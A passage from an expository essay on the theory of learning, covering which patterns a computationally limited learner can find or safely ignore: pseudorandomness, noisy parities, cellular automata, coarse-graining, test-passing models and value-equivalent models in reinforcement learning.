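$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If rules take 1,000 bits to write down, a rule that fits about 70,000 random examples will, with 99% confidence, have an error rate of at most 1%. That is a small dataset by modern standards, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, and for the hard classes nobody knows an efficient way to find one that fits.

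### Separating random content from learnable structure

Finzi and colleagues propose two measures that depend on how much computing an observer can do. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus its expected log loss:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(X)\right] \,\right\}.$$

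The length of the winning program, |*P*\*|, is the data's epiplexity. It measures how much structure the observer can extract. The winning program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability predicts them as well as possible. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 scores low on both.

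Their Theorem 9 applies these measures to a pseudorandom generator *G* with a random seed of *k* bits and an output of *n* bits. If no efficient test has an advantage greater than ε(*k*), then for polynomial-time observers

$$n - 2 - n\,\varepsilon(k) \;<\; H_{\text{poly}} \;\le\; n + c, \qquad S_{\text{poly}} \;\le\; c + n\,\varepsilon(k),$$

where *H* is time-bounded entropy, *S* is epiplexity and *c* is a constant. If a strong generator stretches 256 random bits into a million, Shannon's entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything else. But the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, and the epiplexity is about as low as for coin flips.

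The proof turns a good predictor into a test for randomness. Suppose an efficient model assigns some strings probabilities at least 2ᵗ times the uniform probability, 2⁻ⁿ. Since probabilities add up to one, there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ such strings, and a random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. We can quickly check whether a string is one of them, so the generator's output can't be one much more often than a random string is. Adding up the possible savings over all *t* shows that the model saves at most about 1 + *n*ε(*k*) bits over guessing.

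The theorem requires the seed to be random and unknown when the model is chosen. If the seed were fixed, a program only 256 bits longer could contain it and predict the whole million-bit string. The definition would then count the seed as structure, even if nobody could find it, because the definition limits how long the program runs but not how long it takes to find the program. Finzi and colleagues partly address this in their experiments by including training time in the limit, so a pattern that training can't learn within that limit counts as random.

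### The secret parity, with and without noise

In the 100-bit blocks, the last bit is the parity of a secret set of 20 of the first 50 flips. A learner testing a billion sets a second could try all 47 trillion possible sets in about 13 hours. If the secret set were 200 of 500 flips, there would be more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible sets, too many for any computer ever to test.

This parity is nevertheless easy to find. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if flip *i* belongs to the secret set and 0 if it doesn't. Each block then gives one equation,

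$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \cdots + s_{50}x_{50} = y \pmod 2,$$

where the *x*'s are the flips and *y* is the last bit. Gaussian elimination, the method that schoolchildren use to solve simultaneous equations, finds all 50 unknowns once it has 50 independent equations. Sixty blocks contain enough independent equations more than 99.9% of the time, and solving them takes on the order of 100,000 operations on single bits. Even with 500 flips, an ordinary laptop could do it in well under a minute.

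Elimination becomes unreliable with noise, for example if the last bit is wrong in 10% of blocks, because it adds equations together and one wrong bit spreads through the calculation. With 50 flips, a learner can still pick 50 blocks at random, solve them, test the answer on other blocks, and try again if it fails. About one group in 200 contains no errors, so this should work after several hundred attempts. With 500 flips, only about one group in 10²³ is free of errors. Nobody knows an efficient method for noisy parities in general, and the best known algorithms take time that grows almost exponentially with the number of flips.

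Cryptographers consider it reasonable to assume that noisy parities are hard to learn. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* notes that if they are, it is also hard to find a nearly optimal threshold gate when no gate fits the data exactly. If some gate does fit exactly, linear programming can find one efficiently.

The statistical-query model helps explain why so many methods miss parities. Kearns introduced it in 1993 to study learning from noisy data. The learner queries averages over the data, such as how often one bit matches another, and receives answers accurate to within some tolerance. It never sees individual examples. Random noise shifts these averages in a predictable way, so the learner can correct for it. Many standard methods, including the gradient methods that train neural networks, use data in roughly this way.

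The copied bits in each block are easy to find with such queries. A copied bit matches the flip it copies 90% of the time and every other flip 50% of the time, so 2,450 queries are enough to compare all 49 copied bits with all 50 flips. The last bit matches each individual flip 50% of the time, whether or not that flip is in the secret set.

More elaborate queries don't help much. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, and the squares of a query's correlations with all possible parities add up to at most one. With a tolerance of one part in a thousand, a query can therefore detect at most a million candidate sets. For every other set, the answer expected from pure chance is within the tolerance. Ruling out all 47 trillion sets could take 47 million queries, and the version with 500 flips could take more than 10¹³⁸. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it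 uses the exact bits of individual blocks, but this also makes it so sensitive to noise.

A learner may have enough memory to store a pattern but too little to find it, even when the pattern is a noise-free parity. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Ran Raz, under which a learner needs exponentially many examples to learn parities unless its memory grows at least with the square of the number of bits. Gaussian elimination on 50 flips stores up to 50 equations of 51 bits each, or about 2,500 bits, while the answer takes only 45 bits.

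### Rule 30, forwards and backwards

Finzi and colleagues also looked for hidden patterns experimentally, using cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule numbered 30,

$$\text{new value} = \text{left} \oplus (\text{centre} \lor \text{right}),$$

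where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and ∨ gives 1 when at least one is.

They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on rows before and after eight steps of this rule. When the networks had to predict the result from the starting row, their loss reached the minimum that Shannon's theory allows. In the reverse order, their loss stayed above that minimum. Total entropy is the same in both orders under Shannon's theory, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the totals must differ for a polynomial-time observer if the function is one-way and gives each input a different output.

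They describe rule 30 as conjectured to be one-way. But eight steps are easy to undo when the whole row is visible. To go back one step, guess two neighbouring cells of the earlier row, which can be done in four ways. The rule then determines the cell to their left, since

$$\text{left} = \text{new value} \oplus (\text{centre} \lor \text{right}),$$

and then the next cell to the left, and so on. The ends of the row join up in this experiment, so the calculation goes all the way round and eliminates any guess that contradicts itself. At most four earlier rows survive each step. Eight steps back, there are at most 65,536 candidates, however long the row is. The gap is therefore evidence about what these networks learned in training, and doesn't show that the pattern is beyond every efficient learner.

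In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid the first *h* cells of a 32-cell row and trained a network to predict the row four steps later. The loss approached *h* bits, the uncertainty due to the hidden cells, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with *h*. They would expect this if the network tried all 2ʰ ways to fill in the hidden cells and discarded those that didn't fit the output so far. Hiding a few cells also raised the measured epiplexity, because the network had to learn how to infer them, which the program generating the data didn't do.

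Patterns can be hard to learn in the forward direction too. When Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells, their language models made no progress at predicting the result from the starting row, although they could learn structure in another automaton in the same experiment. A program that knows the rule can compute the answer with only 3,072 cell updates, so data can look random to a particular learner even when an efficient predictor exists.

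### One-way functions and universal prediction

No program can compute Solomonoff's ideal predictor, so a natural fallback is an efficient predictor that handles every source simple enough to run quickly. In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved that such prediction is infeasible exactly when one-way functions exist, as *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) reports.

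Goldberg and colleagues define a demanding version of the task. An unknown program, at most *s* bits long and with access to coin flips, runs for at most *t* steps and prints a sequence of blocks. After seeing some blocks, the learner must generate the next one with nearly the right probabilities. It must succeed at most positions in the sequence, for every such program, and in time polynomial in *s*, *t* and the other quantities involved.

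If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, and a generator with a random seed is a short, fast program. An efficient universal predictor would beat chance on the generator's output, which no efficient algorithm can do.

Now suppose there are no one-way functions. Then the function that takes a program and a series of coin flips and returns the start of the program's output isn't one-way, so an efficient method can usually work backwards from observed data to a program and coin flips that would have produced them. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed that such a method can also choose almost evenly among all the pairs of program and coin flips that fit the data. Running the chosen program a little further then gives a prediction with nearly the right probabilities. This argument covers sources chosen at random, with shorter programs more likely. Goldberg and colleagues leave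 open exactly what it would take to succeed on every short program.

They also consider weaker goals, the weakest of which is to predict the outputs of small circuits slightly better than chance, averaged over circuits and inputs that some efficient process generates. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can do even that, so none is universal, even in a world where every source is a short and fast program. Such a learner could still meet Hassabis's weaker standard, because it could eventually try every seed, though a 256-bit seed could take up to about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

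*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that universal prediction is infeasible exactly when it is at least mildly hard, for typical strings, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a polynomial time limit. This length measures how far the string can be compressed under that limit.

Nobody knows whether one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo used the name "Pessiland" for one possible world in which they don't. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) describes it as a world where NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, contains problems that are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions, so almost all classical cryptography fails. Such a world would be good for learners. Goldberg and colleagues report that Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima have since characterised precisely what learners could do there, although in a different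 setting from the tasks above.

The limits of efficient learning may depend on a different condition for quantum data. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that one form of universal prediction for quantum states is hard on average exactly when "one-way puzzles" exist. These are a quantum analogue of one-way functions and might exist even if one-way functions don't.

### When ignoring these patterns costs nothing

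If a generator is strong, a limited learner can ignore the pattern in its output and treat it as coin flips. By Theorem 9, any efficient rival without the seed saves only a bit or two over the entire string. The learner also avoids using computation on a search that would almost certainly fail.

This doesn't hold for someone who has the key, such as the intended reader of an encrypted message. Keys also sometimes leak, so although an eavesdropper loses nothing today by not trying to predict the messages, if she deletes them she can't read them after a leak.

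A rival may also have a better algorithm. The last bit of each noise-free block looks like a coin flip to a learner that relies on averages, but a rival using Gaussian elimination predicts it perfectly after about 60 blocks. A learner's failures don't show whether its data are random, hidden by strong cryptography, or predictable by a method it hasn't tried.

Extra computing power can matter in the same way. The standard definitions distinguish polynomial time from anything slower, but real competitors may differ only by a factor of a thousand. Finzi and colleagues suggest that smaller gaps, such as that between quadratic time and higher powers, may be relevant to machine learning. They cite an early cryptographic scheme, published by Ralph Merkle in 1978, as secure against attackers limited to quadratic time. If only a gap of that size hides a pattern, a competitor with more computing power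 has a real advantage.

All these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Results about particular ciphers depend on stronger assumptions. A fast method of factoring would break RSA, for example, but other functions might still be one-way.

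Many of the results also concern worst cases. Kearns and Valiant rule out an efficient learner that succeeds on every automaton or formula of a given size, but most of the ones a learner meets may still be easy to learn. Goldberg and colleagues similarly argue that the practical success of machine learning doesn't contradict the theorems, because nobody has shown that practical methods can learn arbitrary circuits.

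*Algorithms and Lower Bounds for de Morgan Formulas of Low-Communication Leaf Gates* (2020) shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, some patterns in *n* bits take exponential time to learn even when the bits are uniformly random. The patterns are formulae of size about *n*²·⁸ whose inputs are parities of those bits. But these formulae can compute pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design to resist prediction. The theorems don't establish how often weather, language or markets produce anything similar.

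## Theories of which details can be discarded

Besides missing cryptographic patterns that it cannot find, a learner may be better off ignoring some details that it could find. A forecaster who knows the pressure and temperature of the air gains almost nothing by also knowing where each molecule is. Physicists and computer scientists have several theories of when details can be safely ignored, and each depends on an assumption about the world or about how people will use the predictions.

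### How much of the past matters

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a series of observations. This is the average number of bits that knowing the past saves in describing the future. If *S*(*T*) is the entropy of a stretch of length *T*, then for a past of length *T* and a future of length *T*′

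$$I_{\text{pred}} = S(T) + S(T') - S(T + T').$$

If the statistics of a process stay the same over time, the entropy of a long stretch has a part proportional to its length and a remainder that grows more slowly. The proportional parts cancel in the formula for predictive information. For example, a thousand fair coin flips add a thousand bits to the entropy but nothing to the predictive information. Bialek and Tishby conclude in *Predictive Information* that predictability comes only from the remainder. As the past gets longer, the fraction of its information that is relevant to the future therefore shrinks towards zero.

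Bialek and colleagues find that predictive information can level off, grow with the logarithm of time, or grow as a fractional power of time, such as the square root. It levels off in the 100-bit blocks, where the last bit is the parity of a secret set of 20 of the block's 50 coin flips. Past blocks help predict future ones only by revealing the set, so a learner that has seen 100,000 bits can replace them with the roughly 45 bits needed to pick out 20 flips from 50. A coin with an unknown bias gives logarithmic growth. Only the number of heads so far matters, and 20 bits are enough to record that number for a million flips. Power-law growth occurs when a learner estimates something like a smooth curve with no fixed formula, because more data keep revealing finer detail. Logarithmic and power-law growth never stop, so in those cases a learner with a fixed amount of memory must eventually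 discard something useful.

This theory justifies forgetting nearly all of the raw past, provided that the statistics don't change. But it measures only how much useful information the past contains. *Information theory and learning*, a thesis that develops the same ideas, describes generalising as the problem of isolating the features of data that have predictive value. Finding those features can be impossible in practice. For example, the output of a strong pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit random seed has 256 bits of predictive information, none of which an efficient learner can use. The information is there because a long enough past determines the seed, and the seed determines the future.

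### Simpler descriptions at larger scales

Coarse-graining is one way to choose which details to keep. It replaces a detailed description with a shorter one that groups many details together, as pressure does for the motions of molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tried this on all 256 elementary cellular automata, the family that includes rule 30. Their procedure was as follows:

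1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, compute what the middle block becomes after *N* steps.
3. Choose a way of labelling the blocks that uses fewer labels than there are possible blocks.
4. Check whether the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's next label. If they do, the labels follow a simpler rule of their own. If not, try another labelling or block size.

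Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose each block of three cells gets the label 1 if all three cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. The labels then follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. Solid stretches of 1s shrink steadily from both ends, and a learner can predict this without tracking the random-looking detail around them.

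Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for all but 16 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetric variants, and they suspect that more computing power would have produced descriptions for these too. Some automata with coarse descriptions are universal computers, so no algorithm can answer every question about their long-run behaviour. One of these is a 14-symbol automaton designed by Albert and Culik. If the entries its designers left open in its rule table are filled in suitably, it reduces to a four-symbol rule under which every cell keeps its value. The four-symbol rule tracks only three kinds of persistent structure.

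The figure of 240 doesn't measure how much predictive power the coarse descriptions keep. Under rule 146, a block can be all 1s after six steps only if 15 particular cells were all 1 at the start. From a random start, that happens to about one block in 33,000. The coarse description remains exactly right, but by then almost all its predictions are that a block is not all 1s. Rule 110 is an even clearer case, because the sequence 01010 can appear in its starting row but never afterwards. Labelling that sequence 1 and every other block of five cells 0 therefore gives a prediction of 0 at every later step, which is always correct but useless. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, report that rules 18, 54 and 126 also reduce to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0.

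Other coarse descriptions keep the information people would want. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a car moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. Labelling each pair of cells by the number of cars in it gives a three-symbol rule that tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also distinguish discarding irrelevant details from discarding relevant ones. An irrelevant detail has no effect on the automaton's long-run behaviour. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of rule 110's 4,096 possible blocks by discarding only irrelevant details. In the reduction of rule 146 to rule 128, by contrast, changing one discarded cell can start a disturbance that spreads without limit but never changes a label. Discarding that detail is therefore safe only if the labels are all one needs to know.

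Coarse descriptions are common because the large-scale rules are highly structured. A table of what happens to blocks of four cells has 4,096 entries and takes up 16,384 bits, but a short program can produce it from the original rule's eight bits. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a coarse description, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules with the same number of symbols. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. Their evidence is numerical, and part of it comes from trivial reductions to rule 0. But in separate tests on randomly generated rules, simpler rules were easier to reduce even when each of the two labels had to cover half of the possible states, which excludes such trivial reductions.

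### Parameters that stop mattering

Coarse-graining groups the states of a system. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this "state-space compression". A learner may also be able to ignore many of the parameters in a model of the system, which the paper calls "parameter-space compression".

A particle hopping along a line shows how the second can happen. Suppose it moves up to three places left or right at each step, with a fixed probability for each of the seven possible moves. The probabilities add up to one, so the model has six free parameters. After 10,000 steps, the particle's position follows a bell curve almost exactly, and a bell curve depends only on its mean and variance. The position's skewness is a hundredth of a single step's, and the next correction has shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its original size. Anyone who sees only the final position can therefore ignore four of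 the model's six dimensions.

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) uses information theory to study how sensitivity to microscopic parameters changes as a description gets coarser. In the physical theories the researchers examine, observable behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and very weakly on the rest. They report the same hierarchy in models from many other areas of science. In their view, it explains why physics has simple large-scale theories and why models with many uncertain parameters can still predict well.

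A learner can drop a combination of parameters here. In the hopping example, it can ignore any change to the seven probabilities that leaves both the mean and the variance the same, but it can't ignore any single probability, because each one affects the mean or the variance.

*Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) points out that the compression also depends on coarse observation. Someone who watches every hop can estimate all seven probabilities and use them to predict the next hop. Better instruments can therefore make a discarded parameter matter again, even though the particle's behavior hasn't changed.

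### Simplicity in the laws of physics

The detailed description of the world may itself be simple. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that neural networks succeed partly because the functions people care about come from physics and are a tiny, unusually simple subset of all possible functions. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs of *n* bits generally takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. For *n* above 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe, so no network could store a typical function of this sort.

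Lin and colleagues appeal to three properties common in physics. Interactions are of low order, so each involves only a few variables. They are local, so things directly affect only what is near them. They are also symmetric, so the same laws apply in different places.

These properties greatly reduce the amount a learner has to store. Consider black-and-white pictures of 32 by 32 pixels:

| Assumption about the pictures | Numbers needed to specify their probabilities |
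|---|---|
| None | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| Only single pixels and pairs contribute to the log-probability | 524,800 |
| Only adjacent pixels form pairs | 3,008 |
| The contributions are the same everywhere in the picture | 3 |

A learner that relies on these assumptions can ignore direct interactions among many variables, direct interactions between distant ones, and laws that vary from place to place. The secret parity is a direct interaction among 21 bits (the 20 flips and the last bit), so such a learner would never consider it. But the learner can't ignore long-range dependencies in general, because each pixel in a picture affects its neighbours, which affect theirs, and distant parts may end up strongly related.

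The argument applies best to data that come fairly directly from physical processes, because simple laws don't guarantee that their results can be predicted with little computation. A chip that encrypts messages obeys local and symmetric laws too, but it combines so many simple steps that its output looks random. Output can also look random without any engineering. In Rule 30, every cell follows the same rule and depends on only three cells, but both the coarse-graining search and the language models that Finzi and colleagues trained on it failed on its long-run behaviour.

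*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) accepts that the useful functions are a tiny subset, but calls "how DNNs [deep neural networks] actually find the functions that work" the more interesting question. A network that recognises dogs has to get from individual pixels to features at the scale of a dog. Knowing that a suitable function is small enough to store doesn't explain how training finds it.

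### Models that pass a limited set of tests

A learner can also drop a pattern if nobody using the learner's predictions could notice that it was missing. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proves a theorem of this kind without assuming anything about how simple the world is.

Let *g*(*x*) be the true probability of some event in situation *x*, such as rain given the morning's conditions. It can be as complicated as one likes. Choose a family *F* of tests, each of which gives every situation a score between 0 and 1, and an error tolerance ε. There is then a model *h* such that, for every test *f* in the family,

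$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)f(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)f(x)]\,\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

If a test picks out winter mornings with falling pressure, for example, the model's estimate of the share of all days that are both in that group and rainy is within ε of the true share. The model combines tests from the family, and the number of tests it needs depends on ε but not on how complicated *g* is.

One of the two proofs builds the model by repeated correction. In a simple version, the model starts by giving every situation a probability of one half. Whenever a test reveals a gap larger than ε, the procedure adds or subtracts ε times that test, then resets any probability below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Each correction lowers the model's average squared error by at least ε². That error starts at no more than a quarter, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 2,500 for a tolerance of 1%.

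A model can pass every test and still be very wrong. Suppose each test can look at no more than 19 of the flips in a 100-bit block. A model that gives the last bit even odds passes all of these tests with no error, because the last bit is the parity of the secret set of 20 flips, and no 19 flips determine it. A test that computes the parity of the whole set would reveal the model's error. Trevisan and colleagues make the same point about functions that are hard to compute. A model of such a function can be wrong on many inputs and still pass if no test in the family distinguishes the inputs where it is too high from those where it is too low.

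The tolerance ε also matters, because a model can be completely wrong about any group that makes up less than a fraction ε of all cases. The theorem implies a known result about networks, that a network's members can be divided into a limited number of groups so that the density of links between each pair of groups predicts the number of links between any two sets of members. The error can be as large as ε times the square of the number of members. A network of a million people with 150 friends each has 75 million friendships, but a tolerance of 1% allows an error of 10 billion, so even a model in which nobody has any friends would be within the tolerance. The result is therefore useful only for networks in which a sizeable share of all possible links exists.

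*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) describes a strengthened form of the theorem that resembles coarse-graining. An efficient program sorts all inputs into groups, and the model predicts each group's actual distribution of outcomes. For outcomes of ℓ bits, there are at most (1/ε)^(2^ℓ) groups. With ε at 0.1, the limit is 100 groups for a yes-or-no outcome but 10¹⁰²⁴ for a ten-bit outcome, so the guarantee is practical only for short outcomes.

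The model in the original theorem is somewhat more complex than the tests it passes. Trevisan and colleagues show that this is unavoidable if the model's size is fixed in advance, because for some functions a slightly larger test can tell any model of that size apart from the function. *Supersimulators* (2025) avoids this by letting the size depend on the function, which yields a model that passes tests much larger than itself. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) uses such models and gives a short proof that they exist. The proof keeps correcting the model with larger and larger tests. The squared error can fall only so many times, so the corrections stop at some size. That size may be very large, which limits how much this helps a learner with little memory.

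*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a standard for judging predictors. In the basic version, as set out in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), a test receives a randomly chosen individual, such as a patient, and an outcome. The outcome is drawn using either the individual's true probability or the predictor's estimate. The predictor meets the standard if every test in a given family accepts the two kinds of pair at nearly the same rate.

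Dwork and colleagues define stricter versions of the standard, in which the tests have more access to the predictor. Suppose every day has a 50% chance of rain, but a forecaster announces 30% on half of the days and 70% on the others, choosing at random. A test given only the day and the weather can't detect the error, but a test also given the forecast can, because it rains on only half of the days with a 70% forecast. Some predictor meets each version, but the stricter versions provably require more complex predictors.

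These results justify dropping any pattern that no test in the family can detect, assuming that every use of the predictions corresponds to a test in the family. That is a strong assumption for a learner meant to be general, because it can't know in advance who will rely on it, and a user with a new kind of question in effect applies a new test.

### How less computing power can require more patterns

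Finzi and colleagues found a case in which a learner with less computing power needs more patterns. The 48-step experiment in which their language models made no progress on rule 30 also covered rules 15 and 54. They used epiplexity, the length of the best model that runs within a time limit, to measure how much structure the language models learned from each rule.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Coarse description found by Israeli and Goldenfeld | Apparent randomness | Structure learned |
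|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of left | Yes | Low | Low |
| 30 | left ⊕ (centre ∨ right) | None | High | Low |
| 54 | centre ⊕ (left ∨ right) | Yes, the trivial rule 0 | Medium | High |

As before, ⊕ means that exactly one input is 1, and ∨ means that at least one is. Under rule 15, each step copies the row one place to the right and flips every cell. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so each cell has the value that started 48 places to its left. The networks learned this quickly and there was nothing more to learn, but on rule 54 their loss kept falling slowly as they trained.

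Rules 30 and 54 are identical except that the left and centre cells swap roles, so their programs are equally short, and a learner that can run them needs the same amount of knowledge for each. For the networks, however, rule 30 produced noise, while rule 54 produced many patterns worth learning. The trivial coarse description of rule 54 doesn't show these patterns, because Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact predictions about labels, whereas a network can gain from patterns that are only approximately reliable.

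A learner can find gliders in rule 54, which are small patterns that move across the row at a steady speed. If it knows the types of glider, their speeds and what happens when they collide, it can estimate a distant future row without computing the rows in between. None of this knowledge appears in the rule itself, and it takes many more bits to write down than the rule does.

Finzi and colleagues tested the trade-off directly by having networks predict rule 54 over 64 steps. Some networks had to give the final row immediately. Others wrote out intermediate rows first, and the researchers included the time and bits these rows required in the model's totals. These networks wrote out 2, 4, 8 or 16 rows, including the last. Only writing out 16 rows gave any advantage over answering immediately.

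With 16 rows, consecutive rows are four steps apart, so each cell depends on nine cells in the previous row, which have 512 possible arrangements. With eight rows, they are eight steps apart, so each cell depends on 17 cells, which have 131,072 possible arrangements. Finzi and colleagues suggest that with fewer intermediate rows, each prediction was still too hard for writing the rows to be worthwhile.

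At low computing budgets, the networks that answered directly did better. As their budget rose, their predictions improved and their epiplexity grew, which Finzi and colleagues interpret as learning more kinds of moving pattern and more of their interactions. Past a certain budget, the networks that wrote out 16 rows did better, and the total description length and epiplexity dropped abruptly. These networks had probably learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues infer this from the measured lengths, so it is less certain than the drop itself.

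A learner therefore needs to know about gliders only if it is short of time. It then needs more memory, because it replaces a long computation with a large store of facts. A learner short of both time and memory can do neither well, so its predictions will be worse.

Finzi and colleagues use this effect to define emergence in general. They call a system emergent if two observers with different time limits need equally complex models to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs a more complex model to predict many steps, and this gap grows with the size of the system. Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, looks like an example, though they have not proved it.

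They also regard the sudden simplification in rule 54 as uncommon, because it requires a short rule that a learner can discover and has enough computing power to run. For natural data and realistic amounts of computing, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, so a learner with less would miss some patterns.

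## What an agent with goals cannot leave out

Average log loss gives every bit of surprise the same weight. An agent that acts cares about some outcomes more than others, so it can be badly wrong about anything that doesn't affect its choices and still choose well. How much it can ignore depends on what it wants now and what else it might want later.

Suppose a driver has just moved to a town where eight roads lead to her office. Four cross the north bridge and four cross the south bridge. Roadworks have slowed one bridge, so every road across it takes 50 minutes. Of the four roads across the clear bridge, one always takes 28 minutes. The other three each take 20 minutes on half of all mornings and 40 on the rest, for an average of 30. The driver wants the shortest average journey. At first she doesn't know which bridge is slow, and each of the eight roads is equally likely to be the 28-minute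 one.

### Models that give the same values

Suppose the driver has learned the average time for every road but believes the three variable roads take exactly 30 minutes every morning. Her log loss on those roads is infinite, because she gives zero probability to what happens. She still picks the 28-minute road, as she would with a perfect model of the traffic.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general account of when such a model is good enough. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less. Planning methods often find the value of a policy π by repeating this update:

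$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right].$$

Here *s* is the current state, *A* is the action the policy picks, *r* is the reward, *S*′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and *v* is any function that scores states. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

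The driver's model gives the right average for every road. But suppose we add a function *v* that scores one point for arriving within 25 minutes. Her model gives the variable roads no chance of earning the point, but the true chance is 50%, so her model is no longer equivalent to the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as we add policies and functions, until only the perfect model is left. With 20 states and five actions, for example, a model has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. If the policies cover every action, ten independent functions leave at most 1,000 free dimensions, and 20 leave none.

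*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives a looser definition, under which two models have to agree only on the values of the policies themselves. For a single reward, more than one model usually satisfies this, even if we consider every possible policy. Planning with any of these models yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The driver's model could predict any songs on her radio, since the songs don't affect her journey.

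But the set of policies has to include the good ones. If the driver's model is accurate only for roads she already uses, it may be wrong about a better road, and she may never choose that road when she plans with the model. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out a single policy can cause this failure if that policy is the only optimal one.

Grimm and colleagues also trained models of limited capacity in two ways, for value equivalence and for maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising log loss. They used three small tasks: moving between four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. Training for value equivalence generally produced better policies, especially when the model's capacity was tightly limited. They also prove that the maximum-likelihood model can fail to be value equivalent even when a value-equivalent model is available. They suggest that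 the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

### Deciding how much to learn

The driver may not need the best road at all. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let an agent choose an easier target when the best action would take too much information to find. They borrow from rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits a message needs if the receiver can tolerate some error. Their agent picks a target action *Ã* that minimises

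$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = I(\mathcal{E};\tilde A) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\bar r(A_\star) - \bar r(\tilde A)\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the number of bits about the environment needed to identify the target. The second is the average squared shortfall in reward compared with the best action *A*⋆. The designer sets β, which determines how many bits are worth learning to avoid a given shortfall.

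If the driver's reward is minus the length of her journey in minutes, three obvious targets compare as follows:

| What the driver learns | Bits | Average journey | Mean squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she picks any road | 0 | 39.75 minutes | 243.5 |
| Which bridge is clear, so she picks any road across it | 1 | 29.5 minutes | 3 |
| Which road is fastest | 3 | 28 minutes | 0 |

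The first bit saves more than ten minutes a day, and the next two together save a minute and a half. Of these three targets, learning nothing is best if β is below about 0.004, learning the bridge is best from there up to about 0.67, and learning the road is best above that. There are also targets in between, such as the ideal target at β = 1, where the agent takes the fastest road about 84% of the time and otherwise uses another road across the same bridge. This requires about 2.1 bits instead of 3.

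Arumugam and Van Roy's agent recalculates its target as it learns. They tested it on problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, including one with 250 options. With a low β it chose almost at random, and with a high β it behaved like Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. At many intermediate values, it found a good enough option sooner than an agent could find the best one. At some, it even found the best option faster than Thompson sampling did.

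These problems exclude delayed consequences, so the agent never has to give up reward now to reach a better position later. *Value equivalence* is designed for problems that have them, and *Deciding What to Model* (2022) uses it in choosing what an agent should model.

### When the world is bigger than the agent

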